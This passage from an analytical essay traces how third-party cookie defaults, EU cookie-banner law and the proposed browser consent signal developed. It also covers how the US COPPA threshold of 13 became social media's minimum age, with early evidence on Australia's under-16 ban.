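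Arthur's model also fits the advertising networks better than it fits the browser setting. Website owners gained from joining the network that others had joined, but a browser did not become better at blocking cookies when other browsers blocked them too. Any browser maker could abandon the common default on its own if it was willing to upset the businesses that relied on it.

### What Apple, Mozilla and Google did later

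By contrast, Apple's Safari restricted third-party cookies from its first version in 2003, according to WebKit's documentation. A third party could set a cookie only if it already had one in that browser, which in practice meant that the user had visited its own site. A popular site with an advertising business could meet that condition, but a pure advertising network seldom could.

Advertisers complained about the restriction. Haygood (2006), in *Third Party Cookies Blocked*, reported it to the WebKit project as a fault, and noted that Firefox allowed third-party cookies by default while Internet Explorer 6 blocked those without a machine-readable privacy policy. Microsoft had therefore moved somewhat from its 1997 position. Other developers added complaints to the report over the next four years, some because the restriction had broken parts of their sites. The project closed the report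 in 2017 without making the requested change, saying that protecting users from tracking had become one of its priorities.

Apple then tightened the default in steps, and in March 2020 Safari began to block all third-party cookies. WebKit's *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More* gave several reasons, including that exceptions could help trackers identify people and that full blocking would stop websites from secretly detecting which other services a visitor was logged in to. It also said the change was smaller than it looked, since Safari already blocked most of these cookies.

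Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind Firefox, needed two attempts to restrict third-party cookies by default. In February 2013 it announced that it would adopt a policy like Safari's. Its head of privacy policy, quoted in AdExchanger's *Firefox to block third-party cookies in privacy update*, cited years of watching Safari's approach, the growing number of companies that tracked people and strong support from users. The general counsel of the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association, called the plan a "nuclear first strike" against the industry, according to Associations Now's *Why Firefox Wants To Block Third-Party Cookies* (2013). Trade groups warned that small online businesses would have to close. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center told ConsumerAffairs, for *Web advertisers attack Mozilla for protecting consumers' privacy*, that Apple had run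 a similar policy for a decade without harming small businesses. But only a minority of people used Safari, so its record could not show what would happen if every browser did the same.

In May 2013 Mozilla postponed Firefox's default cookie blocking so that it could collect data on the effects, according to IAPP's *Firefox cookie blocking by default on pause* (2013). The IAB attributes the delay to an "uproar" from advertisers and retailers, but it also reports Mozilla's technical reason, which was that the policy blocked cookies from some sites owned by the same company as the one being visited and allowed cookies from sites that people had opened by accident. Both explanations may be true. When Mozilla changed the default for all users on 3 September 2019, it blocked only cookies from companies on a published list of known trackers, which dealt with much of the technical problem.

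That change also shows how much a default can increase a setting's use. Mozilla's *Today's Firefox Blocks Third-Party Tracking Cookies and Cryptomining by Default* reported that just over 20 per cent of users already had the protection, and Mozilla expected the change to bring that to 100 per cent. Not all of the 20 per cent had chosen it, because Firefox had been switching it on for new users since June.

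In January 2020, *Building a more private web* (Schuh, 2020) set out Google's plan to make third-party cookies obsolete in Chrome. Dark Reading's *Google* (2020) reported that the company meant to stop supporting them within two years. Google wanted to develop replacements first, under the name Privacy Sandbox, so that advertisers could still measure and target advertisements with less tracking of individuals. An earlier post with the same title (Schuh, 2019), published when Google launched that project, had argued that blocking cookies on a large scale, as other browsers were doing, undermined privacy. Daring Fireball's *Safari Now Has Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking* (2020) voiced a suspicion that Google could have moved much sooner if it had really wanted to.

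Google missed the deadline and dropped the plan in July 2024 (National Law Review, *Google Announces Next Steps for Privacy Sandbox and Tracking Protections in Chrome*, 2025). On 22 April 2025, Chavez announced in *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* (2025) that the browser would not even show users a new prompt about the cookies, citing "divergent perspectives" among publishers, developers, regulators and advertisers, new privacy technology and changes in regulation. Chrome does block third-party cookies by default in Incognito, its private browsing mode. In October 2025, Chavez announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (2025) that Google was retiring most of the replacements because few companies had adopted them. Advertisers had little reason to switch while the old cookies still worked.

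*Cookies* (van Kesteren and Hofmann, 2026) is a draft of the next cookie standard, edited by one engineer from Apple and one from Google. It acknowledges that cookies have "many historical infelicities that degrade their security and privacy".

### Does advertising income predict who changed the default?

| Browser maker | Main source of income | Third-party cookies |
|---|---|---|
| Netscape and Microsoft, 1997 | Software, including servers for websites | Left them on |
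| Apple | Devices | Restricted them from 2003, blocked them all from 2020 |
| Mozilla | Payments from search engines | Postponed a restriction in 2013, blocked known trackers from 2019 |
| Google | Advertising | Announced their removal in 2020, dropped the plan in 2024 |

Browser makers tend to keep third-party cookies when they, or customers they want to retain, earn money from the cookies themselves. This predicts their choices better than whether they live on advertising, which works for Apple and Google but not for Netscape and Microsoft, which kept the cookies without earning much from advertising. Brave, a browser that sells its own advertising, blocks nearly all third-party cookies. Mozilla is harder to classify because search engines pay it out of their advertising revenue, but search advertisements mostly depend on what a person has just typed, so they need third-party cookies much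 less than advertisements on news sites do.

Even this does not give a clear answer for Google. It relied on the cookies to sell advertising on millions of other companies' websites, but it also had a great deal of information from people using its own services. Removing the cookies could have hurt its rivals more than Google, much as Merriman had predicted in 1997 that the largest sites would gain on the networks. The UK's competition authority took up this concern, and Google made formal commitments to it in 2022. Regulators may also be wary of letting a company change a default it profits from.

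The courts also put pressure on Google. PPC Land's *Google keeps cookies* (2025) points out that the April 2025 announcement came five days after a US court ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the advertising technology market. The timing suggests a link, but Google had already abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies nine months earlier, so the ruling could explain at most the decision to drop the prompt.

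Apple also had an advantage unrelated to its income. It restricted third-party cookies from the first version of its browser, when no website yet earned anything from Safari users. Mozilla and Google had to take away something that businesses already relied on. Mozilla's success in 2019 suggests that a company can still do this when little of its own income is at stake, although Firefox had lost market share since 2013, so advertisers had less to lose. With so few browser makers to compare, the effect of income is hard to separate from the effect of starting early.

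## What happened when the law met a settled practice: cookie banners

While browser makers were deciding what to do about third-party cookies, the European Union passed laws about them. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 let companies store cookies on people's devices if they explained why and offered a way to refuse. This opt-out did little for people who did not know they were being tracked.

In 2009 the EU amended the directive and replaced the right to refuse with a requirement of consent. A company now had to explain why it wanted to store or read anything on a user's device and get the user's agreement first, unless the cookie was necessary for something the user had asked for, such as a shopping basket. By then most leading browsers had accepted third-party cookies by default for about 15 years.

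The advertising industry argued almost nothing had changed. The amendment's preamble said users could express consent through their browser settings. IAB Europe, a trade association, took this to mean the EU had "kept the existing opt-out regime for cookies", according to Research Live's *IAB Europe says nothing to fear from EU cookie rules*. On this reading, anyone whose browser accepted cookies had agreed to them. The lawyer Struan Robertson called the interpretation optimistic, because legislators had rejected a version that mentioned browser settings in the article itself, which carries more legal weight than the preamble.

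The EU's national privacy regulators, who then met as the Article 29 Working Party, sided with Robertson in 2010. They called it a fallacy to treat an unchanged setting as a clear sign of what a user wanted, since the average person did not know about the tracking. Three of the four major browsers accepted all cookies by default, so sites could place cookies before users had a chance to agree.

That opinion was only advisory, and governments applied the directive in different ways. A law firm's survey, Fieldfisher's *Cookie 'consent' rule* (2015), found that 27 of 31 European countries had adopted the consent requirement by April 2015. Some insisted on express agreement in advance, while others let companies infer consent, for example from browser settings. Many websites told visitors that continuing to read meant accepting cookies.

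The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, set a stricter standard for consent across the EU. In October 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, applied it to Planet49, a German company that ran online prize draws. People who entered had to untick a pre-ticked box to refuse advertising cookies. The court ruled that neither the pre-ticked box nor pressing the button to enter the draw was valid consent to cookies (*Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent*, 2019), so websites could no longer plausibly argue that silence was consent.

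### Why websites ask and browsers do not

The directive applies to whoever stores or reads the cookie. For third-party cookies, that is usually an advertising network, which has no page of its own where it can ask for consent. The website has such a page, and the regulators held that it shared some of the responsibility because its pages send the visitor's browser to the network. Browser makers neither place nor read the trackers' cookies, so they had no duty to ask for consent, and their browsers could go on accepting every cookie they received.

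There were reasons to ask people site by site, since consent has to be specific and someone may trust a newspaper but not a betting site. But the regulators accepted that a user could consent once to an advertising network for all the thousands of sites it covered, as Pinsent Masons' *Cookie consent can't be implied from browser settings, say privacy watchdogs* reported.

In practice, most websites ask for consent separately, and the effort of refusing adds up. If someone visits 20 unfamiliar websites a week and refusing takes 10 seconds longer than accepting, refusing everywhere would take almost three extra hours a year, while a browser setting would take a few seconds once. Many sites also record a refusal in a cookie, so people who regularly delete their cookies have to refuse again.

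The websites that ask users for consent to tracking also earn money when users agree. Willis had warned that a default against tracking would be slippery, because companies would keep asking users to give it up. EU law created such a default and let the companies word the request for consent.

### How many banners let people refuse

In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) measured what the companies did with that freedom. They chose up to 500 popular websites at random from each of 30 European countries, 11,364 in all. The banners of 2018 are no longer online, so they used two public web archives to rebuild the pages as they were at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. A program then opened each page, looked for a banner and classified its buttons.

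The program found a banner on 2,479 sites throughout the six years. In 2018, only 73 of them, or 2.94 per cent, offered buttons both to accept and to reject. By 2024, the number had risen to 760, or 30.66 per cent. The program still found no reject button on roughly seven in ten sites, six years after the GDPR took effect and five years after the Planet49 ruling.

The trend is more reliable than the exact figures. The researchers checked 500 sites by hand and found that the program had detected only 53 per cent of the banners. The archives had also visited the sites from American addresses, and some sites show banners only to Europeans, although a test on live sites suggested that this made a fairly small difference. The comparison between countries used a lenient measure, which counted a reject button at any level of the banner, even behind a settings menu, and the researchers did not test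 whether sites honoured a refusal.

They then compared the countries' compliance with the activity of their regulators. These six show how much both varied:

| Country | Banners with a reject option, 2024 | Cookie cases | Total fines | First guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 61% | 15 | None recorded | 2020 |
| Spain | 43% | 74 | €37 million | 2019 |
| Slovakia | 43% | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |
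| France | 42% | 43 | €645 million | 2020 |
| Greece | 21% | 4 | €0.4 million | 2020 |
| Lithuania | 14% | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |

Across 23 countries, compliance was higher where regulators had published guidance on banners (a correlation of 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match) and where they had brought more cases (0.42). Taken separately, guidance could statistically account for about 38 per cent of the variation in compliance between countries, and cases for about 18 per cent (the squares of the correlations).

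Neither correlation shows that regulators caused the difference. A country whose people care about privacy may have both a busy regulator and more careful websites. Regulators also influence sites outside their borders, which may be how Slovakia reached the French level without a recorded case. The case counts came from a volunteer-edited database run by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, and better-known regulators may have more of their decisions in it. With only 23 countries, a few unusual ones could change the result, and the correlation with cases was only just statistically significant.

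### The French fines

Changes over time within one country are better evidence, and France is the clearest example. Its data protection authority, the CNIL, published recommendations on cookies in 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to comply. Dimova and colleagues saw no marked increase in reject buttons after either the publication or the deadline. On 31 December 2021 the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse.

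The share of French sites with a reject button had risen by 16 per cent by March 2022, and it rose by another 22 per cent by September. In April, Google announced a new banner with a reject button, which it introduced across the EU. Meta made similar changes outside France as well. The researchers suggest that some sites reacted to the fines at once and others waited to see what Google would do.

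The French group contained only 81 sites, so each jump was fewer than 20 sites. Reject buttons also became more common in much of Europe in 2022, and the CNIL was not alone in applying pressure. In May 2021 noyb had sent draft complaints to about 500 websites that used banners from the supplier OneTrust, and 42 per cent had fixed the problems by August. The share of OneTrust banners with a reject button rose from 33 per cent in March 2021 to 47 per cent at the end of 2022. A second large rise across Europe, in 2024, has no obvious cause. One of the researchers works at the CNIL, which has an interest in showing that its fines worked.

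Even so, the timing suggests that guidance without a penalty did little in France, although across Europe guidance correlated more strongly with compliance than fines did. Both findings could be true if websites follow guidance mainly when they believe a fine could come next. Denmark is hard to explain this way, because it has the highest compliance and no recorded fines.

### What a missing button is worth

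*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens and colleagues, 2020) found that removing the reject button from a cookie banner's first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment tested different banners on only 40 volunteers as they browsed, but the effect is close to the 27-point average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for defaults in general.

Some websites that can no longer hide the reject button now use "pay or consent", which requires visitors to either agree to tracking or buy a subscription. Rasaii, Gosain and Gasser, in *Thou Shalt Not Reject* (2023), found this model on 0.6 per cent of about 45,000 websites, but on 8.5 per cent of the thousand most popular in Germany. Meta adopted it for Facebook and Instagram in Europe in November 2023. Regulators disagree about when it is lawful, so Dimova and colleagues left it out of their measure of compliance. Measured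 compliance could therefore rise while refusing became more expensive.

### The companies that supply the banners

Few website owners want to write a consent form that satisfies 30 national regulators, so an industry has grown up to do it for them. Its firms, called consent management platforms, supply the banner, record each visitor's answer and pass it to advertising companies. Dimova and colleagues found them on 12 per cent of the websites they studied in 2018 and 40 per cent in 2024. Over that period, the number of sites using OneTrust rose from 11 to 917, and the number using Cookiebot rose from 136 to 1,090. Google also supplies banners, through a service connected to its advertising business.

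A supplier's banner template is also a default for the website owner. In 2024, 55 per cent of Cookiebot's banners had a reject option, compared with 13 per cent of those from the free tool Cookies Consent and 27 per cent of those without a known supplier. Part of the gap may reflect who chooses which product, since a company worried about fines will probably pay for a more carefully designed one.

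The suppliers do not seem to have led the improvement. Reject buttons spread at a similar pace on sites that made their own banners, and no large supplier ever moved all its customers to a compliant design. Regulators usually pursue the website, so suppliers have little to fear. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to keep consent rates high, and some offer "consent optimization", which includes testing versions of a banner to see which gets the most agreement.

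The cookie banner now has all three markers of a hardened default. Websites copy it from one another, and Europeans expect to see it. Banner suppliers earn their income from it, while publishers and advertising networks rely on the consent it collects. European legislators helped create this settled practice while trying to change an older one, and that made the next reform harder.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

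An alternative to banners on every site is to let people answer once, in the browser. Browser makers tried this with Do Not Track, which Firefox introduced in 2011 and other browsers soon adopted. When a user turned it on, the browser sent a message with every request, asking the recipient not to track them. Most companies ignored the message because no law clearly required them to act on it.

In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. American advertising groups replied that a setting chosen by Microsoft did not express the user's wishes, so their members did not have to honour it. European regulators had used similar reasoning in 2010, when they said that users did not agree to tracking just because their browser allowed it. Both were right that an untouched setting reveals little about its user, but they disagreed about how to treat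 people who had expressed no view. Microsoft gave up the default in 2015, and the web's main standards body closed its working group on the signal in 2019.

Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, works in almost the same way but has legal force in parts of the United States. California requires companies to treat the signal as a valid request to opt out of the sale and sharing of the user's data. Kollnig (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem*, counts twelve states with such a requirement. At least 385,000 websites have implemented Global Privacy Control, according to IAPP's *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU* (2026). In October 2025, California passed the Opt Me Out Act, which requires every browser to offer an opt-out signal by January 2027.

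Kollnig, a law and technology researcher who has worked on such signals, points out that online advertising has not collapsed in California. But so far the signal has come mainly from privacy-focused browsers and add-ons, whose users sought protection. The new law will be a better test because it will bring the setting to the most popular browsers. Their users will still have to find it and turn it on, and the evidence on defaults suggests that most will not.

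### Article 88b

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar system for Europe as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws that came with a separate one for the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that people had spent too much time answering questions about cookies (quoted in Heer, 2026, *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners*).

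The central provision was a new Article 88b of the GDPR. According to PPC Land (2026), users would have recorded their choices once, in a browser or a digital identity wallet, which would have sent them to each website as an automatic signal. Websites would have had two years to start obeying the signal, and large browser makers four years to build it in. Users could still have consented to particular sites or purposes, and news media would not have had to obey the signal. A companion provision, Article 88a, required websites to let people refuse with a single click and then to wait six months before asking again.

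The signal would mainly have stopped websites from asking users for consent themselves. It would not have given users a new right, because European law already treats silence as a refusal. The dispute was largely about how many people would consent once websites no longer did the asking.

Google argued, in a paper filed in the German parliament's lobbying register, that consent would collapse if browsers asked for it instead of websites. It said people on a website can weigh what they get in return for their data, but a browser would ask them about millions of sites they have never visited. Google relied partly on Apple's App Tracking Transparency, the prompt that has asked iPhone users since 2021 whether an app may track them. About 78 per cent refuse. Implement Consulting Group, in a study for Google, predicted that browser-level consent would cut consent rates by 60 to 65 per cent. Google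 puts the current rate on European websites at about 70 per cent, so the predicted cut would bring it down to between 25 and 28 per cent.

The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. If most people who accept on a banner would refuse in a browser, the banner may be producing much of the agreement. The 70 per cent comes from websites that often lack a reject button, and Nouwens and colleagues found that this alone raises agreement by more than 20 percentage points. Wording matters as well. Agreement nearly doubled, from 13 to 25 per cent, when Apple used a milder prompt for its own advertising, though Google describes the rise as small. These comparisons don't test the same wording on a website and in a browser, so they can't show how much the location matters.

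noyb, which supports the change, also chose figures that suited its case. It says that only 3 to 10 per cent of people want tracking, while banners get consent rates of up to 90 per cent, but it does not name the studies. It adds that browsers already send websites a user's preferred language and could send a tracking preference just as easily.

The largest figure in the debate is Implement's estimate that European businesses would lose €40 to 50 billion a year, or 30 to 35 per cent of what they earn through digital advertising. This refers to advertisers' sales, but a customer whom one firm fails to reach may buy from another. Governments were mostly worried about lost income for newspapers and other media that sell advertising space. Google cites an estimate by Usercentrics, which sells consent banners, that this space sells for 50 to 60 per cent less without valid consent. Kollnig expects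 a short-term loss at most and thinks there is hardly any evidence of a lasting one, though there is also little evidence against it.

noyb replied that the media had nothing to fear because they were exempt. Google's answer to this is persuasive. A newspaper can show a reader an advertisement for running shoes because another site recorded an interest in running, and that site would not be exempt. Publishers had a further worry, which was that the companies behind the browsers would gain power over them. The German media group Bertelsmann, in *Digital Omnibus*, warned of new digital gatekeepers, and an executive at the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet told Digiday that the proposal would "hand over power to browsers". Google opposed it too, although it makes the most popular browser, because its advertising business depends on the consent.

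Polish business associations argued in a joint statement published by Lewiatan (2026) that valid consent has to be specific and informed, so users can refuse every site with a general signal but can hardly use it to give valid consent to companies they have never heard of. The objection is strong, and it suggests that in practice the signal would have been a standing refusal with exceptions for particular sites. Websites would then have had good reason to ask for an exception, perhaps with another banner, so the rule on repeated requests might have mattered as much as the signal.

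EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, accepted the aim of making refusals last but disliked the procedure, and wanted a full legislative proposal with an assessment of its effects. In February 2026, two official EU data protection bodies supported the automated signal but objected to other parts of the package.

### The Council's decision

The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. On 18 June 2026 a Council draft left out Article 88b. Germany, France and Poland had asked for this, according to noyb. The draft kept Article 88a, but governments removed it too when they settled their negotiating position in October.

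| Text | Browser signal | Wait before asking again after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Websites must obey it | 6 months |
| Council draft, June 2026 | Removed | 6 months |
| Council position, October 2026 | Removed | 4 months |

The October position keeps the consent rule in the ePrivacy Directive but lists six purposes that need no consent. One is measuring the performance of advertisements matched only to the page they appear on (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Some banners would probably disappear, but any site that tracks people for advertising would still need one.

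Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany had wanted the effects assessed first and a wait of only three months, with exceptions. In September, a coalition of 19 civil society groups, businesses and academics had urged the EU in noyb's *Open Letter* (2026) to "kill the cookie banner".

As of December 2026, none of these changes is law. Parliament could still restore Article 88b, but its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package, and Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps there as far apart. Rudl expects Parliament to agree on its position in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council can begin. By then, California's browser law should already be in force.

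## How a privacy law's age threshold became the age for social media

The minimum age for social media began with a law, unlike the cookie default, which industry set and legislators then tried to change. In 1998 the US Congress chose 13 as the age threshold in a law on children's data. Companies turned it into a minimum age for accounts, and many parents then took it to be the age at which social media becomes safe.

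### How Congress settled on 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA, grew out of a broader proposal by Edward Markey, then a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, to include a privacy bill of rights for all consumers in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Opponents removed it, so he tried to get one for children at least, as he told the journalist Jargon for *How 13 Became the Internet’s Age of Adulthood*. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, surveyed more than 200 websites for children. Very few posted a privacy policy or asked for a parent's consent before collecting data. The FTC recommended a law, which had to define who counted as a child.

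Markey's first bill covered everyone under 16. Online retailers objected because teenagers were a lucrative market. Civil liberties groups objected because a 15-year-old who had to ask a parent first might not look up information about birth control or abortion, or find help with abuse at home. Kathryn Montgomery, whose Center for Media Education had pushed the FTC to investigate children's websites, shared the civil liberties groups' concern. She told Jargon that the two camps rarely wanted the same thing.

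The lower number came from advertising. Regulators in the United States and elsewhere had used "under 12" as a rule of thumb for marketing to children since the 1970s, according to Lee Peeler, a former FTC official who helped write COPPA. He said the rule had support from research on when children can tell advertisements from other content. Such research has little bearing on whether a 13-year-old can cope with bullying or approaches from strangers. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Why 13?* (2021), written by the institute's head, describes the age as the result of a negotiation between policymakers and industry, with no basis in studies of adolescent development.

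Markey told Jargon that 13 "was too young and I knew it was too young then", but that it was the best he could get. COPPA took effect in April 2000, four years before Facebook launched, so the legislators who voted for it were not deciding who should use social media.

### Why companies ban children instead of asking their parents

COPPA allows a social network to accept an 11-year-old if it first tells her parents what data it collects and gets their verifiable consent. But this is expensive, because the company has to reach a parent, check that the person who answers is one, and handle the child's data under stricter rules. When Jargon was writing, a violation could cost more than $42,000.

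A website aimed at children always has these duties. A general website has them only if it has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13. Suppose the 11-year-old tries to join a general social network, which asks for her date of birth. If she answers truthfully, the company knows her age and must either get consent or turn her away, and it loses only one user by turning her away. If she claims to be 13, the company can legally open the account and collect her data, as long as it does not find out her real age.

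Companies therefore have a reason to ask for an age but little reason to check the answer, since a better check would find more children whom they would have to remove or get consent for. The cheapest response was a line in the terms of service banning everyone under 13. By 2011 Facebook, YouTube and Gmail all had that limit. Sites made for children, such as Club Penguin, instead cut features or asked parents for consent, often through a credit card.

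Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2011 that the company banned under-13s only because of COPPA, and that younger children should be allowed to join for the sake of their education. The age limit spread because it was the easiest way for each company to avoid COPPA's requirements, whereas Netscape and Microsoft had kept third-party cookies because the setting suited them and their customers.

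### What parents thought the limit meant

The best early evidence on parents is in *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011), which reports a July 2011 online-panel survey of 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. Of those with a 12-year-old, 55 per cent said the child had a Facebook account. Among the parents who knew about the sign-up at the time, 76 per cent helped with it.

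Only about 260 parents answered about a 12-year-old, so the 55 per cent figure has a margin of error of about six points by a standard calculation. It is more likely to be too low than too high, because parents cannot report accounts they do not know about.

Few of these parents knew that the age limit had anything to do with privacy, so most were probably not trying to get around a privacy law. In conversations before the survey, parents often told the researchers that Facebook and Twitter were "mature" sites for teenagers who could handle the risks. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who interviewed families over five years, also found that parents and children thought the limit was a safety warning. Jargon compares the limit to the PG-13 rating for films.

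This misunderstanding helps explain why parents could take the age limit seriously and still break it. Parents who read it as advice about a typical 13-year-old could make an exception for a mature 11-year-old. One mother told danah boyd, the study's lead author, that her 11-year-old daughter was mature for her age and would use Facebook on a computer in the living room. She asked whether letting her daughter join would make her a bad mother.

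The ban had some effect. A 2011 Pew Research Center survey, which boyd and colleagues cite, found that 45 per cent of 12-year-olds who went online used a social network, compared with 82 per cent of 13-year-olds. That 37-point gap is hard to explain only by 12-year-olds hiding their use, though some may have done so. In Europe, researchers found that use among under-13s was generally higher in countries where the leading network had no age limit.

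But the children who got in gave a false age and did not go through the consent procedure that COPPA was meant to guarantee. They could also miss any protection a company offered to its younger users. The false age also stays in the company's records, so a child who claims to be 13 when she is 10 will be listed as 16 when she is 13, and as an adult when she is 15.

boyd and colleagues concluded that legislators should avoid privacy rules based on age altogether. Their survey supports a narrower conclusion, which is that an age rule enforced only by asking users will produce a lot of false ages. It cannot show what would happen if companies had to check.

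### How the number reached Europe

COPPA protects only children in the United States, but most companies wrote one set of terms for the whole world. The age limit of 13 therefore applied to European children before it appeared in any European law.

The European Commission also used 13 in its 2012 proposal for the GDPR. Article 8 of the final text sets the age at 16 but allows each country to lower it to 13. Germany kept 16, for example, while Sweden chose 13. Like COPPA, Article 8 covers consent to the use of data. A service that relies on consent must get it from a parent if the child is below the national age, but the article does not set a minimum age for joining a social network.

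Where the age rose above 13, the new rule met an installed base, meaning the accounts already in use when it arrived. FOSI points out that teenagers who had legally used social networks for two years suddenly needed a parent's permission to continue, and that many quickly found ways to avoid asking. (Britain's later code for children's data covers everyone under 18, but regulates how services treat minors rather than whether they may join.)

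American attempts to raise the age ran into the same difficulty. Jim Steyer, the head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, pressed unsuccessfully for a higher limit when the FTC updated its COPPA rules in 2013. Markey, by then a senator, later proposed extending the law to children aged 13 to 15. Stephen Balkam, the founder of FOSI, told Jargon that it was hard to imagine a 14-year-old giving up social media while waiting for a parent's verified consent.

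By then, 13 was an entrenched default that rivals had copied and parents expected. Outside businesses had depended on cookies, but few needed the age limit to be exactly 13. The platforms and the teenagers were the ones who depended on it, because the platforms earned money from users aged 13 to 15 and those users relied on their accounts to keep up with friends.

### Australia raises the age to 16

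Australia was the first country to try to remove under-16s' accounts from social media. Its parliament passed the law in barely a week in 2024 and gave the public 24 hours to comment, according to *Australia banned under-16s from social media* (Swan and Gossling, 2026). Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from holding accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, considers that the rule covers ten services, including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalties.

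The Australian law differs from COPPA in two relevant ways. It restricts accounts rather than data collection, so a parent's consent does not lift the limit. It also calls for age assurance, meaning any method of checking or estimating a user's age, such as a face scan, an identity document or an inference from how someone uses the service. eSafety told platforms that a self-declared age was not enough. Its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, noted in *New regulatory guidance released to support social media industry* that many companies already estimate their users' ages from behaviour and language, and said she expected them to use those estimates to protect children.

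Australia's law reverses the incentive under COPPA. An American company is safer if it does not know that a user is 11, whereas a company in Australia that could have worked out a user's age and did not try may have failed to take reasonable steps. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta, for example, uses AI to scan posts and profiles for clues such as birthday parties and school grades, and that it said in August 2026 it had removed access to more than 750,000 Australian accounts.

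### The first three months

eSafety is following more than 4,000 families for two years, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its academic partner. It surveyed 4,121 children and one parent of each just before the law took effect. In March and April 2026 it returned to about a quarter of them, and eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports on the 803 who were still under 16.

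| | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| **Children aged 10 to 15** | | |
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Said children without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| **Their parents** | | |
| Said accounts are common among their child's peers | 73.4% | 60.0% |
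| Felt pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Did not know their child had used social media (among parents whose child had) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Of every 100 children in the study, 37 had an account both before and after the law took effect. Another 13 had one before but not after. Of those 13, 10 still used a restricted platform without an account of their own, and only three had stopped. Five children who had no account before the law had one afterwards.

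YouTube dominates the figures for use, so they are less informative than they look. Nearly three quarters of the children still used YouTube after the law took effect, though only 23 per cent had an account. Anyone can watch YouTube without logging in, and the law does not forbid that. Use of TikTok hardly changed, going from 35.8 per cent before the law to 34.6 per cent after. Snapchat was the only restricted platform whose use clearly fell.

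eSafety asked the 357 children who still had an account how they had kept it, and allowed more than one answer. Half (50.2 per cent) said that a platform had not yet asked them to verify their age. Another 37.1 per cent had an account that gave their age as 16 or over, and 18.2 per cent said that an age check had got their age wrong. Deliberate evasion was less common. Only 7.4 per cent had used a VPN, which hides a user's location, and 10.9 per cent had help from a parent.

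eSafety treats a listed age of 16 or over as a way of bypassing the new law. Some of those ages may be much older than the law, since a child who gave a false age to meet the old limit of 13 could already have been 16 on paper in December 2025. The survey did not establish when children had entered them.

The figure for parental help is much lower than the 76 per cent in the American survey, although the questions were different. Most of the Australian children may have needed no help because nobody had stopped them, which is a simpler explanation than their parents being more law-abiding. Cruz Condren, a 14-year-old from the Gold Coast, did need help. He told Swan and Gossling that he lost his Snapchat account after about a week and recovered it within seconds by having his mother scan her face.

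### How reliable are the figures?

eSafety is evaluating a law that it also enforces, and blaming the platforms for poor results suits a regulator that is preparing a case against them. Stanford and an independent advisory group reviewed the report, which reduces the concern. The explanation also rests on what children said, and some may have preferred "nobody asked me" to admitting a trick.

The study also has no comparison group. The children were about four months older at the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts. Without the law, the share with accounts might have risen slightly, so the law's effect could be a little larger than the 10-point fall.

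A separate study, *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), dealt with this problem by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over it. According to the financial site Switzer, the team surveyed 408 adolescents just before the law took effect and again three months later. More than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Two thirds had met some form of age check, but the most common form was a request to state their age, the same method that had failed under COPPA.

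Older teenagers seem to have complied least. Max Planck Society's *Social media* describes surveys of about 970 teenagers in March and April, which found that only 27 per cent of 14- and 15-year-olds were obeying the ban. eSafety's lower figures for account holding include children aged 10 to 12, many of whom had no account when the ban began.

Surveys of parents may overstate the fall in under-16s with accounts, since more parents may now be unaware of what their children do online. Swan and Gossling quote an earlier eSafety figure of a 37 per cent drop, while the fall from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent is a drop of about 20 per cent. The larger figure probably comes from a survey of parents that eSafety ran for its first compliance update.

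The number of closed accounts is also a poor guide. Platforms have deactivated more than five million, but Australia has only 1.2 million people aged 13 to 16. Many children had several accounts, and some opened new ones.

### Has the norm moved?

When the law took effect, Inman Grant predicted in eSafety's *Australia makes history with the social media minimum age* that a minimum age of 16 "will create normative change". The survey partly supports this prediction. Children and parents changed their beliefs about what other families do, but there is much less evidence that they changed their minds about what families should do.

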